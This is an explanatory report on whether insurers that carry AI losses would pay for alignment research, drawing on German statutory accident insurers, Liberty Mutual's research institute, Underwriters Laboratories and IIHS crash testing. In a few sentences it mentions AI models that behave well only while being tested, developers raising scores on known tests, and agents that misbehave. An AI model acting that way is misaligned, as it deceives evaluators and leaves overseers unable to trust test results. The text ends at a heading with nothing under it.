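# Would insurers that carry AI losses pay for alignment and safety research?

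## What an insurer gains from paying for safety research

Insurers sometimes pay for research into preventing the losses they cover. Property insurers funded standards and certification for electrical equipment when electricity was new, and after the Second World War American car insurers funded ratings of how well cars protect people in a crash. AI now causes insured losses too. A coding agent can introduce a bug that shuts down a company's systems, or a model can reproduce copyrighted text, and whoever has to pay for the damage may claim on their insurance. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies, while start-ups and a few large insurers have begun to sell cover for it.

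Technical research could make AI losses rarer. It includes alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, and checking that they do), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and robustness (keeping a model's behaviour stable when its inputs are odd or hostile). Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives a reason why frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, may do too little of it. Each pays the full cost of its safety research, while its competitors get much of the benefit. An insurer that covered several of these developers would care about how much they cost it in claims, not which one outcompeted the others. Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is fairly hopeful about insurers'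 role, but many insurance scholars are not. Whether an insurer would pay for the research depends on how it earns its money and how much of the benefit it could keep.

### How insurance works

In an invented example, 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance every year of an AI accident that costs $1 million. About ten firms lose $1 million each year and the rest lose nothing, so the average loss is $10,000 per firm. An insurer offers to cover these losses for a yearly premium of $13,000. Firms accept because a million-dollar loss would hurt them far more than paying $3,000 a year above their average loss. The insurer collects $13 million and pays out about $10 million, give or take $3 million in a typical year. The remainder covers its expenses and profit, and it also earns interest on the premiums until claims are due.

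All of this assumes the accidents are independent. Suppose instead that all 1,000 firms rely on the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them at once. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other one. It would have to save all its premiums for 77 years to cover that. Losses that hit many policyholders at once from one cause are called correlated losses, and pooling does not even them out. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect AI to produce correlated losses because most companies that use AI depend on foundation models from a handful of developers.

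An insurer can protect itself by holding more capital, which is expensive, or by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. But a reinsurer that covers many insurers may find that the same model failure causes losses at all of them. An insurer can also set a policy limit, the most it will pay under a policy, or write an exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS, cites a news report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies. If a policy neither names nor excludes AI, the insurer may be carrying the risk without having charged for it, which insurers call silent cover.

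Customers create two further problems. The first is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A firm that would have tested its chatbot for a month may test it for a week if an insurer will pay for the lawsuits. Insurers can counter this with inspections and with deductibles, which make the customer pay the first part of each loss. The second problem is adverse selection, which arises earlier, when the policy is sold, because a firm knows things about its own AI systems that the insurer doesn't. At a flat premium of $13,000, firms with a 3% chance of an accident rush to buy and firms with a 0.1% chance stay away, so the insurer ends up with much riskier customers than it priced for.

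Ownership also matters because it determines who keeps any savings. Shareholders own most big insurers. A mutual belongs to its policyholders, so the savings go back to them when claims fall. In a pool, several insurers share one class of risk, often because none of them wants it alone. A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, and a pure captive insures nobody else. Trout names Google and Microsoft among the companies that already insure themselves this way. A pure captive adds little to the incentive for research, because its parent would bear the loss anyway.

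### Pricing research, loss control and upstream research

"Insurers fund safety research" can mean several things, and the differences matter for AI. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists risk-based pricing, loss prevention services, and research and education separately among the things liability insurers do that resemble regulation. A similar division works for AI.

Pricing research estimates how likely and how large losses are. An insurer might hire people to attack a customer's AI agent (red-teaming), see how often they can make it leak data, and set the premium accordingly. Trout points out that this is an advantage over nuclear power in its early days, since anyone with access can stress-test a live AI system quite cheaply. Pricing research pays even if it prevents no losses. According to a Cato Institute article on insurance markets, insurers that predict claims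 better than their competitors prosper, while slower ones end up with the customers others have learned to avoid. The insurer also has a strong reason to keep its findings to itself.

Loss control reduces the losses of the insurer's own customers through inspections, required safeguards and advice. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes an AI version in which the insurer monitors a developer throughout the policy and continues cover only if the developer fixes safety problems as they turn up. This makes the customer safer, but other developers become safer only if they copy the fix.

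Upstream research makes the technology itself safer for everyone. For example, if an interpretability method let developers find and remove deceptive behaviour before release, every company that used the improved models would benefit, whoever insured it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) names some research that insurers might fund: methods for controlling AI agents that developers cannot trust, tests for dangerous capabilities, and "possibly" interpretability. Trout does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their policyholders' existing products. That rules out a fair amount of alignment research, including programmes that aim to replace today's models with systems that are safe by design.

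The same research can improve both pricing and safety. A test for dangerous capabilities helps an insurer set a price, and it also makes the model safer if the developer fixes the problems found. Crash ratings for cars served both purposes too. For any example, the question is whether the insurer would still have paid if it had gained only more accurate pricing, or if its competitors' customers had received the same benefit for free.

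### Would an insurer want fewer losses?

An insurer may have a financial reason to pay for preventing accidents, even though it sells protection against them. The standard explanation comes from *Outsourcing Regulation*, by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), which argues that insurers often regulate safety better than governments do. The condensed version published by the Cato Institute gives two reasons. Before the sale, an insurer that knows a cheap way to cut risk can require it, charge less than its rivals and win customers, some of whom could not have afforded cover otherwise. After the sale, the insurer has already collected the premium, so every loss that doesn't happen saves it money.

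Their article also explains why an insurer might pay for safety that its customers would not buy for themselves. Lojack is a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it deters car theft in general, and much of the benefit goes to other drivers. An individual owner ignores that benefit, but an insurer that covers many cars takes it into account, and insurers often take 20% off the premium for owners who install one. Much of the benefit of an AI developer's safety research similarly goes to its competitors, so an insurer that covers many developers has more reason to pay for the research than any one of them does.

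An insurer that pays to make its customers safer may then lose them. A rival that spent nothing on safety can offer them a lower premium, or the customers, now safer, may decide they no longer need insurance. Making insurance compulsory solves only the second problem. Trout takes this objection from Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose 2022 article is the main attack on the idea of regulation by insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but they argue that this mostly offsets losses that insurance itself causes, and that reducing losses below what they would have been without insurance is much harder.

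Avraham and Porat, in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, go further and argue that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in keeping the world somewhat dangerous. Customers pay more than their average loss to be rid of uncertainty. An accident that is impossible or certain involves no uncertainty, so the most profitable level of risk lies somewhere in between. Their example is the self-driving car, which might shrink the car insurance business by 60% by 2050 and which they say insurers have tried to slow down. But car insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags, and no single insurer sets the level of danger in society. Each one mostly wants lower claims this year. For AI, the worry seems remote at the moment because so many insurers are trying to get the risk off their books. Avraham and Porat also make an exception for extreme correlated losses, which insurers do try to prevent because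 such losses could bankrupt them.

The evidence that Trout collects is mixed and gives both sides some support. Insurance sometimes leads firms to pollute more when the pollution is frequent and small, but it appears to reduce harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks. Studies also find that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses than competing insurers do, as you would expect if an insurer's rivals benefit from what it spends on prevention.

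### A funding condition

The argument about who keeps the benefit fits into one line of arithmetic. Let L be the yearly insured losses of the whole market, d the fraction of them that a research project would remove, s the insurer's share of the market, and T the number of years before competition brings premiums down to match the lower losses. An insurer that cares only about money should pay for the project if

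s × d × L × T > the cost of the project.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI losses cost insurers $500 million a year and a $5 million research project would cut those losses by 2%, or $10 million a year. If premiums take two years to adjust, insurers as a group would save $20 million before the savings pass to customers, for a net gain of $15 million.

| Who decides (invented figures) | Share of market | Yearly insured losses | Gain over two years | Pays $5m for the project? |
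|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insurer | 10% | $500m | $2m | No |
| Pool of the whole market | 100% | $500m | $20m | Yes |
| The same pool after exclusions | 100% | $100m | $4m | No |

The lone insurer turns down a project worth four times its cost, because 90% of the benefit goes to its rivals. It would need a quarter of the market to break even. A pool of all the insurers would fund the project, because its members share the whole benefit. In the last row, exclusions remove 80% of the exposure, and even the pool turns the project down. (The 80% is invented and unrelated to the share of exclusion requests that regulators approved.) Accidents are still as frequent and as costly, but other people now pay for most of the losses, so the research has lost most of its value to the insurers. With these figures, the pool stops paying once exclusions pass 75%. Policy limits reduce L in the same way,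 which weakens the incentive to fund research into catastrophes most.

How long an insurer keeps the savings from safety research deserves more attention than it usually gets. Weil notes that commercial liability policies run for a year at a time, so in a competitive market with well-informed insurers, the savings might last for only one renewal. A mutual's policyholders own it, so when premiums fall, they keep the benefit for as long as the research stays useful. For AI, that may not be long. Trout concedes that lasting safeguards are hard to identify while the technology changes this fast, and a method that worked on last year's models might do little for the next ones.

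The value of d is mostly guesswork. It has to account for the chance that the project succeeds, so a 20% chance of removing a tenth of all losses counts as 2%, and for the chance that anyone uses the result. An insurer of hospitals and law firms can pay for a better way of training models but can't make the developer adopt it, whereas it can make a hospital switch on a safeguard. Loss control has another advantage for a small insurer, which spends less on inspections because it has fewer customers. A research project costs $5 million whatever the insurer's size.

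Steadier losses also free capital. Trout explains that volatile losses force an insurer to hold a larger buffer, which limits how much cover it can sell. Suppose the project also makes it less likely that one fault hits everybody at once, so that the pool, after exclusions, can hold $20 million less capital. If capital costs the pool 10% a year (again, an invented figure), that saves $2 million a year, or $4 million over the two years. Together with the $4 million of avoided claims, the gain is $8 million, and the pool should now pay for the project. Research into shared failures can therefore be worth more to an insurer than research that prevents the same dollar amount of small, scattered losses.

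The formula leaves out quite a lot. Lower premiums may bring in new customers, and big companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it. Both give an insurer more reason to pay for research. But Avraham and Porat point out that an insurer that takes charge of a customer's safety can become liable itself if an accident follows. Negligence law can also discourage research. Courts tend to judge a firm's care against what the rest of its industry does, so research that raises the industry's standard can make previously acceptable conduct negligent. Trout notes that a monopoly insurer might therefore prefer to leave the standard where it is.

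The formula also compares research only with doing nothing, but insurers have other options. They can dispute claims, or spend the money on lawyers who help customers avoid paying victims, which lowers the insurer's payouts without reducing accidents. They can also exclude AI losses from coverage, but then they lose the premiums for that coverage and their reason to study the losses.

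## Statutory accident insurers and workplace safety research

The law requires Germany's statutory accident insurers to cover accidents at work, accidents on the way there, and recognised occupational diseases, so they can't drop a risk the way commercial insurers are dropping AI. Nearly every employer must also join the insurer for its industry. A roofing firm, for example, must pay into the construction insurer. Employers pay the whole contribution, and in exchange the law shields them from most lawsuits by injured workers. DGUV (2026), the insurers' umbrella association, counts about 3.6 million insured firms and institutions and 68 million people with cover, including schoolchildren.

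By the funding condition, statutory accident insurance is close to the ideal setting for research. Each insurer has its market to itself, so no rival can undercut it, and it may pay a pension for decades to someone who has an accident this year. Their research spending is therefore a useful guide to what an AI insurer might spend under similarly favorable conditions.

### What German employers pay for

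At the end of each year, an insurer subtracts its other income from its spending and divides the difference among its members. A firm's share depends on its payroll, the danger class of its trade and a rate that the insurer sets for the year. BGN, the insurer for food and hospitality, set its 2025 rate at 0.333 per €100 of pay, according to its *Geschäftszahlen 2025*. A hypothetical hotel with a €1 million payroll and a danger class of 3 would owe 10,000 × 3 × 0.333, or €9,990. The insurers work much like mutuals with compulsory membership. They have no shareholders, so members pay less when costs fall.

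Prevention is a legal duty for these insurers. Unfallkasse Berlin, the city's public-sector insurer, must prevent accidents with "all suitable means" (*Jahresbericht 2025*). The law also makes research into occupational diseases one of the insurers' tasks, and since 2021 their associations have had to publish a yearly account of it, which DGUV does in *Forschung zu Berufskrankheiten*. The other 2024 figures below come from DGUV's yearly statistics (DGUV 2026) and its own accounts (*Bericht über die Prüfung der Jahresrechnung zum 31. Dezember 2025*).

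| Germany, 2024 | € million | Compared with contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' and public bodies' contributions | 16,354 | 100% |
| Compensation | 12,298 | 75% |
| Pensions (part of compensation) | 6,193 | 38% |
| Prevention | 1,496 | 9.1% |
| Everything the umbrella association spent | 250 | 1.5% |
| Research on occupational diseases | 5.6 | 0.03% |

The insurers spend about €9 of every €100 they receive on prevention. Most of that pays for people who visit workplaces, which is loss control in this report's terms. The insurers employ about 5,300 prevention staff, including nearly 2,400 inspectors. In 2024 these staff made 478,000 inspections and recorded 1.2 million faults.

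The accounts don't list total research spending, but they allow an upper estimate. The umbrella association runs the three research institutes, largely on a levy from its member insurers, and also has a research fund that pays grants to outside scientists. Everything the association spent in 2024 came to 1.5% of contributions, and much of that went on administration, buildings and training. Individual insurers also pay for some research on questions specific to their industry, but they would have to spend a lot on it to push total research spending above 1.5%. The levy rose from €205 million in 2024 to €220.9 million in 2025.

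The disease research is the only part with an exact figure. In 2024 the insurers ran or financed 131 projects and spent only €5.6 million on them. Occupational diseases cost them almost €1.9 billion that year, so they spent about 30 cents on this research for every €100 of disease costs. The research would pay for itself if it reduced those costs by 0.3% for a single year.

Insurers probably don't spend more on research partly because it can't reduce most of their current costs. The farm accident insurer SVLFG (2026) granted 1,066 new accident pensions in its last financial year, 1.75% of the pensions it was paying. The rest had been granted in earlier years, for accidents that research can no longer prevent. Another reason may be that useful projects of this kind are cheap, so money may not be what limits this research. A study of exoskeletons on building sites has a budget of about €660,000.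 Rebuilding a test rig for welding-fume extractors, one of the more expensive projects on the list, costs €1.6 million.

### Who chooses the research

The three institutes divide the work. IFA, near Bonn, measures dust, noise and vibration, tests machines and helps write standards. IPA, in Bochum, does medical research. IAG, in Dresden, mostly trains people and turns findings into practical advice. The insurers commission or initiate at least 80% of the institutes' projects, according to DGUV's *Strategische Ausrichtung der Institute der Deutschen Gesetzlichen Unfallversicherung*, a strategy paper from June 2024. The institutes avoid fixed five-year plans so that they can take up whatever the insurers need next. IPA, which is also an institute of the Ruhr University, runs longer projects, but a committee of insurers and scientists steers its programme, and even those projects must have a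 direct application in workplaces or schools.

This research is applied and tied closely to customers' needs. It fits Trout's expectation that insurers would leave speculative work on new kinds of AI to others. Even an insurer with no competitors and a legal duty to do research mostly funds research on questions it already has.

Such research can still change a product for everyone. In the 1980s and 1990s, many hospital staff became allergic to the latex in their gloves, and some developed asthma. IPA's predecessor in Bochum measured latex allergen in the air of hospital rooms and compared the levels with staff symptoms. The powder inside the gloves carried much of the allergen. German workplace rules then restricted powdered latex gloves, and the health workers' insurer pressed hospitals to switch to powder-free ones. It helped a great deal that these already existed. *Primary Prevention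 of Natural Rubber Latex Allergy in the German Health Care System* (Allmers, Schmengler and Skudlik, 2002) tracked glove purchases and the insurer's case reports, and found that suspected allergies declined as powdered gloves disappeared. The study had no control group, and people may report an allergy less once the publicity has passed. But the cause was specific and the timing fits, which makes this better evidence than most.

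Other countries differ slightly in who pays for the research and who chooses it. Quebec's single public accident insurer funds most of the research institute IRSST out of employers' premiums. France's INRS gets its money from employers' contributions to the work-accident branch of social security. Employers and unions have equal numbers of seats on both institutes' boards, and each institute has a budget in the tens of millions a year.

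Switzerland is the most interesting of the three because its insurers compete for part of the market. The public insurer Suva has a monopoly in construction, manufacturing and other riskier industries, while private insurers compete to provide accident cover for most offices and shops. The law adds a prevention surcharge, long set at 6.5%, to every work-accident premium, and a national commission decides how to use the money. A private insurer can't win customers by spending less on prevention because its rivals' customers pay the same surcharge.

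### Did prevention make work safer?

German firms reported 1.65 million work accidents in 1995 and about 755,000 in 2024, a fall of 54%. Hours worked rose by almost a fifth over the same period, although a new reporting method in 2018 makes the hours a little hard to compare. Prevention spending rose from €608 million to €1.5 billion. The insurers see a connection between the spending and the fall in accidents, and DGUV's *Daten Fakten Trends* uses the slogan that prevention pays off. The economics magazine iwd credits better safety standards with a fall of about 13% in the number of accident pensions after 2010. Believing either claim would require knowing how accidents and pensions would have changed anyway.

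The timing does little to support the insurers' case. From 1995 to 2005, accidents fell by 44% while prevention spending rose by 34%. From 2009 to 2019, spending rose by 40% and accidents fell by less than 2%, or by about 13% per hour worked. The insurers may have already made the easy improvements by then, or something else may have caused the earlier fall. German construction employment peaked around 1995, after reunification, and then shrank by roughly a third over ten years. This would tend to reduce accidents, because construction is dangerous work. Combining DGUV's *Meldepflichtige Arbeitsunfälle* with the employment figures gives about 44 accidents per 1,000 full-time workers in construction in 2024, against 11 at the insurer that mainly covers offices and services.

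The shift away from heavy industry is a much weaker explanation for recent years. Construction's share of full-time work among the commercial insurers rose from 5.4% in 2015 to 6.2% in 2024, and the share of wood and metal firms barely changed. These shares go by the employer's industry, so they would miss a carmaker that replaced welders with programmers. The timing of the fall in accidents also weakens the case for prevention. Work accidents rose slightly between 2015 and 2019, dropped by 13% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and have stayed low. Inspectors did not cause that drop. Short-time work explains some of the initial fall, and working from home probably explains part of what has lasted.

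Even within one industry, a fall in accidents doesn't always mean that work became safer, because the amount of work may have fallen more. Between 2023 and 2024, accidents fell at all nine commercial insurers. In wood and metal, though, accidents fell by 2.2% and full-time work by 2.6%, so the accident rate rose slightly. The rate also rose slightly in chemicals and raw materials. In construction, it fell by a little under 2%.

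Commuting accidents offer a rough comparison group, since an insurer has far less control over the roads than over a factory. They fell by 34% between 1995 and 2024, while accidents at work fell by 54%. Safer cars, better emergency medicine and a general drift towards caution could therefore explain much of the improvement at work, and something particular to workplaces could explain the rest. According to the dpa news report *Mehr Unfälle bei Weg zu Schule und Arbeit*, work accidents have recently continued to fall while accidents on the way to work and school have increased.

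America's record is another reason not to give German institutions too much credit. Most American states leave this insurance to competing companies. The US injury rate still fell from 6.38 per 100 workers in the mid-1950s to 3.0 in 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Farewell to the Liberty Mutual Research Institute for Safety* (2017). Yearly deaths at work fell from more than 13,000 in 1958 to 4,836.

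Prevention very likely did some good, since a fair number of the 1.2 million faults recorded each year must have been real hazards, such as missing guard rails. But these figures can't show how much good it did, and they are even less useful for judging research, which is a very small part of the prevention budget. DGUV also notes that its prevention figure covers only the insurers' own spending, and that firms certainly spend several times more carrying out the measures.

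### AI in machine safety

These insurers already pay for some research on the safety of AI, because AI is starting to be used in machines that can crush people. A safety function is the part of a machine that prevents injury, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand breaks the beam. A camera with a neural network could do the same job more flexibly, for example by stopping a robot only when a person comes too close. But engineers normally certify a safety function by calculating how often its parts will fail, and a neural network can fail even when every part works, for example because a worker is wearing a coat unlike any in the training images.

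IFA has set up a centre for AI and big data that works on problems like this. In *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), two of its researchers, André Steimers and Moritz Schneider, catalogued the ways risk can enter an AI system. Their list includes poor robustness, models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, too little human control, and ordinary problems such as faulty hardware. Alignment researchers would recognise several of these.

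Still, IFA's work is very different from alignment research. IFA needs to know whether a narrow system does one job reliably under known conditions. Alignment researchers work on general-purpose models, which might behave well only while someone is testing them, a problem IFA doesn't have to solve to certify a camera.

The insurers also have little financial reason to go further. They pay for injuries and illnesses, so they would owe nothing if an AI agent deleted a company's customer records. A misaligned model would cause them losses mainly by injuring workers through machinery it controlled, or by making workers ill. Their research follows the losses they carry, and so far very few of those losses come from the kind of AI that alignment research is about.

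### Liberty Mutual's research institute

The American insurer Liberty Mutual did similar work for 63 years without a monopoly or any comparable legal duty. Its Research Institute for Safety opened in Hopkinton, Massachusetts, in 1954. By 2006 it had 11 laboratories, ran about 70 projects at a time, and had published nearly 400 peer-reviewed papers in 15 years, according to Insurance Journal (2006). Liberty said then that no other insurer owned such a facility.

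Barab (2017), a former acting head of the US workplace safety agency OSHA, mentions the institute's studies of drowsy driving, falls and weight limits for airline baggage. Its researchers also found that workers with lower back pain who got opioids early were at greater risk of long disability and prolonged opioid use. New treatment guidelines then strongly discouraged early opioids for such injuries. The institute also published a yearly estimate of what serious workplace injuries cost American employers, which came to $59.9 billion for 2014. That estimate is closer to pricing research, but much of the rest was upstream research that any competitor could use for free.

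In May 2017 Liberty Mutual announced that it would stop research for peer-reviewed journals on 6 June (Goodman, 2017, *Liberty Mutual Closes Curtain on 60 Years of Safety Research*). The building stayed open, with an industrial hygiene laboratory, a driver training programme and a training centre for claims staff. Liberty kept these services, which help its own customers or its own operations, but ended the research that helped everyone.

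The company gave Paduda (2017), in *Liberty Mutual drops the Research Institute*, only the vague explanation that it was "revisiting our approach to accessing research", and it promised to keep funding some work at universities. Paduda, a consultant in the industry, thought the motive was money but noted that nobody at Liberty had said so. In 2015 Liberty had also announced that it was pulling back from workers' compensation, the American insurance for work injuries, because of rising medical costs and changes in state rules. That gave it a business reason too, since an insurer with fewer injured workers to pay for gains less from preventing injuries.

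Competition made things worse. Paduda writes that employers commonly change insurers over a few percent of premium, and a former buyer commented under the article that their firm sometimes switched every year. Such an employer has no reason to pay extra for research that will be published in a journal anyway. Paduda thinks Liberty should have used the institute to build its brand. It had done so to some extent. Tom Leamon, a former director of the institute, recalled in another comment that an executive credited it with setting Liberty apart when the company entered China.

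Liberty is also a mutual, so in theory its policyholders should have been glad to pay for research that lowered their claims for years, but the institute still closed. Policyholders who may leave at the next renewal have little reason to care about savings that come later. The company could still afford research. Two years after the closure, it announced a $25 million, five-year collaboration with MIT on artificial intelligence.

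Liberty's 63 years of funding before the closure also show that a large insurer in a competitive market can pay for public safety research for decades, as long as the business is big enough and its managers want the research. But nothing obliged Liberty to continue when those conditions changed.

### Monopoly, legal duty or long-lasting liability

Swiss building insurance helps separate the possible explanations. A public monopoly insures buildings against fire and natural hazards in 19 of the 26 cantons, and private companies compete in the other seven. The economist Gebhard Kirchgässner compared the two groups in *On the Efficiency of a Public Insurance Monopoly* (2007). The monopolies charged lower premiums, spent more on prevention and had less damage to pay for. He saw the prevention as one reason for the lower premiums.

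The comparison calls for caution because several of the seven competitive cantons are Alpine, where avalanches and floods are a bigger worry than in Zurich. The monopolies also help pay for fire brigades, which other public budgets have to cover in cantons without a monopoly, so some of the extra prevention may be the same spending from a different budget. The comparison is still valuable, particularly because claims for fire damage to buildings are settled quickly and don't involve pensions.

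| | No competitors | Legal duty to prevent losses | Claims that last for decades | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German accident insurers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Research continues |
| Swiss cantonal building insurers | Yes | Yes | No | More prevention than private insurers |
| Liberty Mutual | No | No | Yes | Research institute closed after 63 years |

Long-lasting liability looks like the least important of the three. Liberty had long claims and closed its institute, while the Swiss building insurers have short claims and spend heavily on prevention. Long liability does increase the savings from prevention. The average German accident or disease pension costs about €7,900 a year per injured or sick person, so preventing one that would have run for 30 years saves around €237,000 before any increases. But under the German system, long liability may even weaken the incentive a little, because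 contributions cover each year's costs as they arise. Today's employers pay for prevention, and much of the saving goes to whoever is in business in 2050. This is tolerable only because the insurer and most of its members can't leave.

Monopoly and legal duty are harder to separate, since the insurers in the table have either both or neither. The duty alone seems to be a rather weak source of research. Its wording, "all suitable means", could justify almost any budget, and in Germany it has led to thousands of prevention staff but a research share somewhere below 2%. The duty probably does more to protect research from cuts than to expand it. Monopoly removes the competition for customers that contributed to the closure of Liberty's institute.

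The Swiss accident surcharge suggests, though, that a monopoly may not be necessary as long as every competitor has to pay the same amount. A levy achieves that while leaving several insurers in the market. An AI version could add a small percentage to the price of every AI policy and give the money to safety researchers. But Swiss employers must buy accident insurance, whereas a company that disliked the AI levy could avoid it by going without cover, unless the law required AI developers to buy insurance too.

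## Fire, car and malpractice insurers that shared research

Swiss insurers share the cost of prevention because the law requires it, but American insurers have shared research without such a law, most clearly in fire, car and medical malpractice insurance. They either paid into a common fund or opened their claims files to the same researchers. The losses were frequent and fairly similar, which made them much easier to learn from.

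### Electrical equipment and Underwriters Laboratories

In 1892 Chicago was building a world's fair out of cheap plaster and jute, with miles of electrical wiring. Fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories. Two insurers' associations instead brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for insurers in Boston. Merrill checked the exhibits for hazards, and the insurers issued the policies partly because of his inspections.

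Merrill had already suggested to the Boston insurers that someone should test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they declined. In Chicago, shareholder-owned fire insurers and some equipment makers agreed to pay for the testing. The laboratory opened in 1894 above a fire station, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers from across the country, soon began to contribute. In 1895 Merrill and a few assistants completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. A safer light switch would reduce fires for every insurer, so no single company had much reason to pay for testing one. Through an association, each paid only a small part of the cost.

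To have a device tested, a manufacturer sent the laboratory samples and a description of what the device was supposed to do. The engineers burned, corroded or dropped the samples and sent favourable results to the insurers that subscribed to their bulletins. In 1916 the average test took a month, and about half of the products passed. From 1906 the laboratory also sold a label for approved products, and its inspectors visited factories to check that later batches matched the samples. It issued 50 million labels in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

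The insurers stopped being the laboratory's main source of money in 1917, when it separated its finances from the National Board and began to rely on manufacturers' fees. Merrill wanted independence from what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda, and an official at the National Board worried about lawsuits over products that the laboratory had judged. Merrill put the insurers' total contribution at a quarter of a million dollars.

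Fees also dealt with free riding. Manufacturers paid to test their own products because the label helped to sell them, and insurers only had to keep taking the label seriously. But a laboratory that depends on its customers' fees has a conflict of interest. Underwriters Laboratories charged customers whether their products passed or failed, and it gave councils of outside experts, many of them prominent insurance men, the power to approve its findings. A manager at Hartford Fire Insurance chaired its board from 1921 to 1938, so insurers kept some influence after they stopped providing most of its funding.

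The laboratory also did some research that any builder could use, whoever insured the building. Its engineers set fire to building columns and wall finishes to see how long they would last. Once a room's contents were fully ablaze, a wall of wood lath and plaster lasted about five minutes, and the most common cheap substitute lasted less than two.

We can't easily tell how many fires all this prevented. Americans still lost nearly $500 million to fire in 1921, which one of the laboratory's vice presidents called disgraceful, but that doesn't show that testing failed, because homes and factories were adding electrical equipment so quickly. The evidence that testing changed products is better. After an early report criticised several standard sprinklers, their manufacturers visited the laboratory and began making the improvements it had suggested.

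Research that insurers pay for can reduce the losses they cover while adding to harms they don't, as it did with asbestos. The laboratory's first official report, in March 1894, found that a brand of asbestos paper was fireproof. Later work by the laboratory and other fire experts helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools, where it protected people from fires but killed others who inhaled the fibres. Fire insurers paid for burned buildings, so lung disease did not show up in their claims. An AI insurer that covered only data leaks could make a similar mistake by rewarding companies for deleting an AI agent's logs. Other people might need those logs to find out why the agent misbehaved.

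### The factory mutuals

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium after making the mill harder to burn down. The insurer refused because it charged good and bad mills the same rate, so Allen and other mill owners founded a mutual to insure one another. It and later mutuals accepted only well-protected factories and sent inspectors to check them.

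Inspectors have to know which protections work, so the mutuals began doing research. In the 1880s one of their engineers, John Freeman, measured how water flows through fire hoses and nozzles. Their successor, now called FM, sets fire to full-size stacks of warehouse goods at a research site in Rhode Island. In the 1980s its researchers developed a sprinkler that reacts fast enough to suppress a fire in high stacks of goods. Older sprinklers could often only keep such a fire from spreading.

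FM is an exception to the rule that a single insurer in a competitive market won't pay for upstream research. Ownership by policyholders alone doesn't explain this, because Liberty Mutual was also owned by its policyholders and it closed its research institute. The difference is probably that FM mostly insures large commercial property, and its customers want engineers who can tell them which sprinklers a new warehouse needs. Research improves that advice, so customers have a reason to pay for it besides lower premiums years later. Fires at big industrial sites are also so expensive that preventing one could cover a good deal of research.

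### How car insurers pay for crash tests

Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, now have more than 100 member insurers, which write 94% of America's private car liability premiums, according to IIHS's *Membership*. Nearly all the insurers that could have benefited from the research for free therefore help to pay for it. Insurers also run IIHS and hold almost every seat on its board (IIHS, 2026).

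The institute divides its yearly budget among members in proportion to their liability premiums. If the budget were $50 million (an invented figure), a company with 10% of the members' premiums would pay $5 million. Companies that insure more cars gain more from safer cars, so the dues roughly match the benefit. The dues also add about the same percentage to every member's costs, so they don't put any member at much of a disadvantage. New members pay only 20% of their share in the first year and reach the full amount in the fifth. Each new member reduces what the others owe.

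A company that left the institute would save its dues and still benefit from safer cars, but it would lose access to data. Members that write about 85% of private car liability premiums send in their claims, and the combined records go back to 1981. Insurers use them to see how often owners of a particular model claim and how much the claims cost, which helps them set prices. Members' dues therefore pay for pricing research and safety research together. The institute keeps much of the loss data for members and publishes the crash ratings for everyone. Members also benefit from the publicity, since they can put their own logos on the institute's videos. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want insurers to set up a similar research body for AI.

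### From a crash test to a safer car

A crash rating begins with a type of accident that kills people in cars that otherwise do well. By 2012 most new cars protected their drivers well when a large part of the front hit something, but people still died when only a front corner struck a tree or pole. These impacts missed the main energy-absorbing beams and could push the front wheel back towards the driver's feet. The institute designed a test that drives the car at 40 miles an hour into a rigid barrier, which catches a quarter of the car's width on the driver's side.

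Engineers measure how far the structure pushes into the driver's space, how the dummy moves and how much force its head, chest and legs take. They combine these measurements into a published rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In the first round, only three of 11 luxury and near-luxury cars were rated good or acceptable. Buyers could compare the ratings and competitors could advertise theirs, so manufacturers had a commercial reason to strengthen that corner, and many did within a few years.

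Some carmakers strengthened only the side that the institute tested. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side, and only one would have earned a good rating there too. The institute began to rate the passenger's side the following year. Anyone who pays for AI safety tests should expect the same from developers, who can improve a model's score on a known test much faster than a carmaker can redesign a frame. To be useful, a testing programme has to budget for finding out what its tests miss.

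In 2011, two of the institute's researchers, Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund, checked whether better ratings in its side-impact test went with fewer deaths. They used ten years of American crash records to compare how often drivers died in driver's-side crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The risk was 64% lower for cars rated acceptable and 49% lower for those rated marginal.

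The institute was evaluating its own ratings, and careful people may choose safer cars. But the study compared drivers who had already been in a crash, which removes much of the second problem, and the risk of death fell with each step up the rating scale. This is strong evidence that the test measures real differences in crash protection, but weaker evidence that the ratings themselves saved lives, because side airbags were becoming more common in those years and carmakers might have made some of the same changes without the ratings.

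### The campaign for airbags

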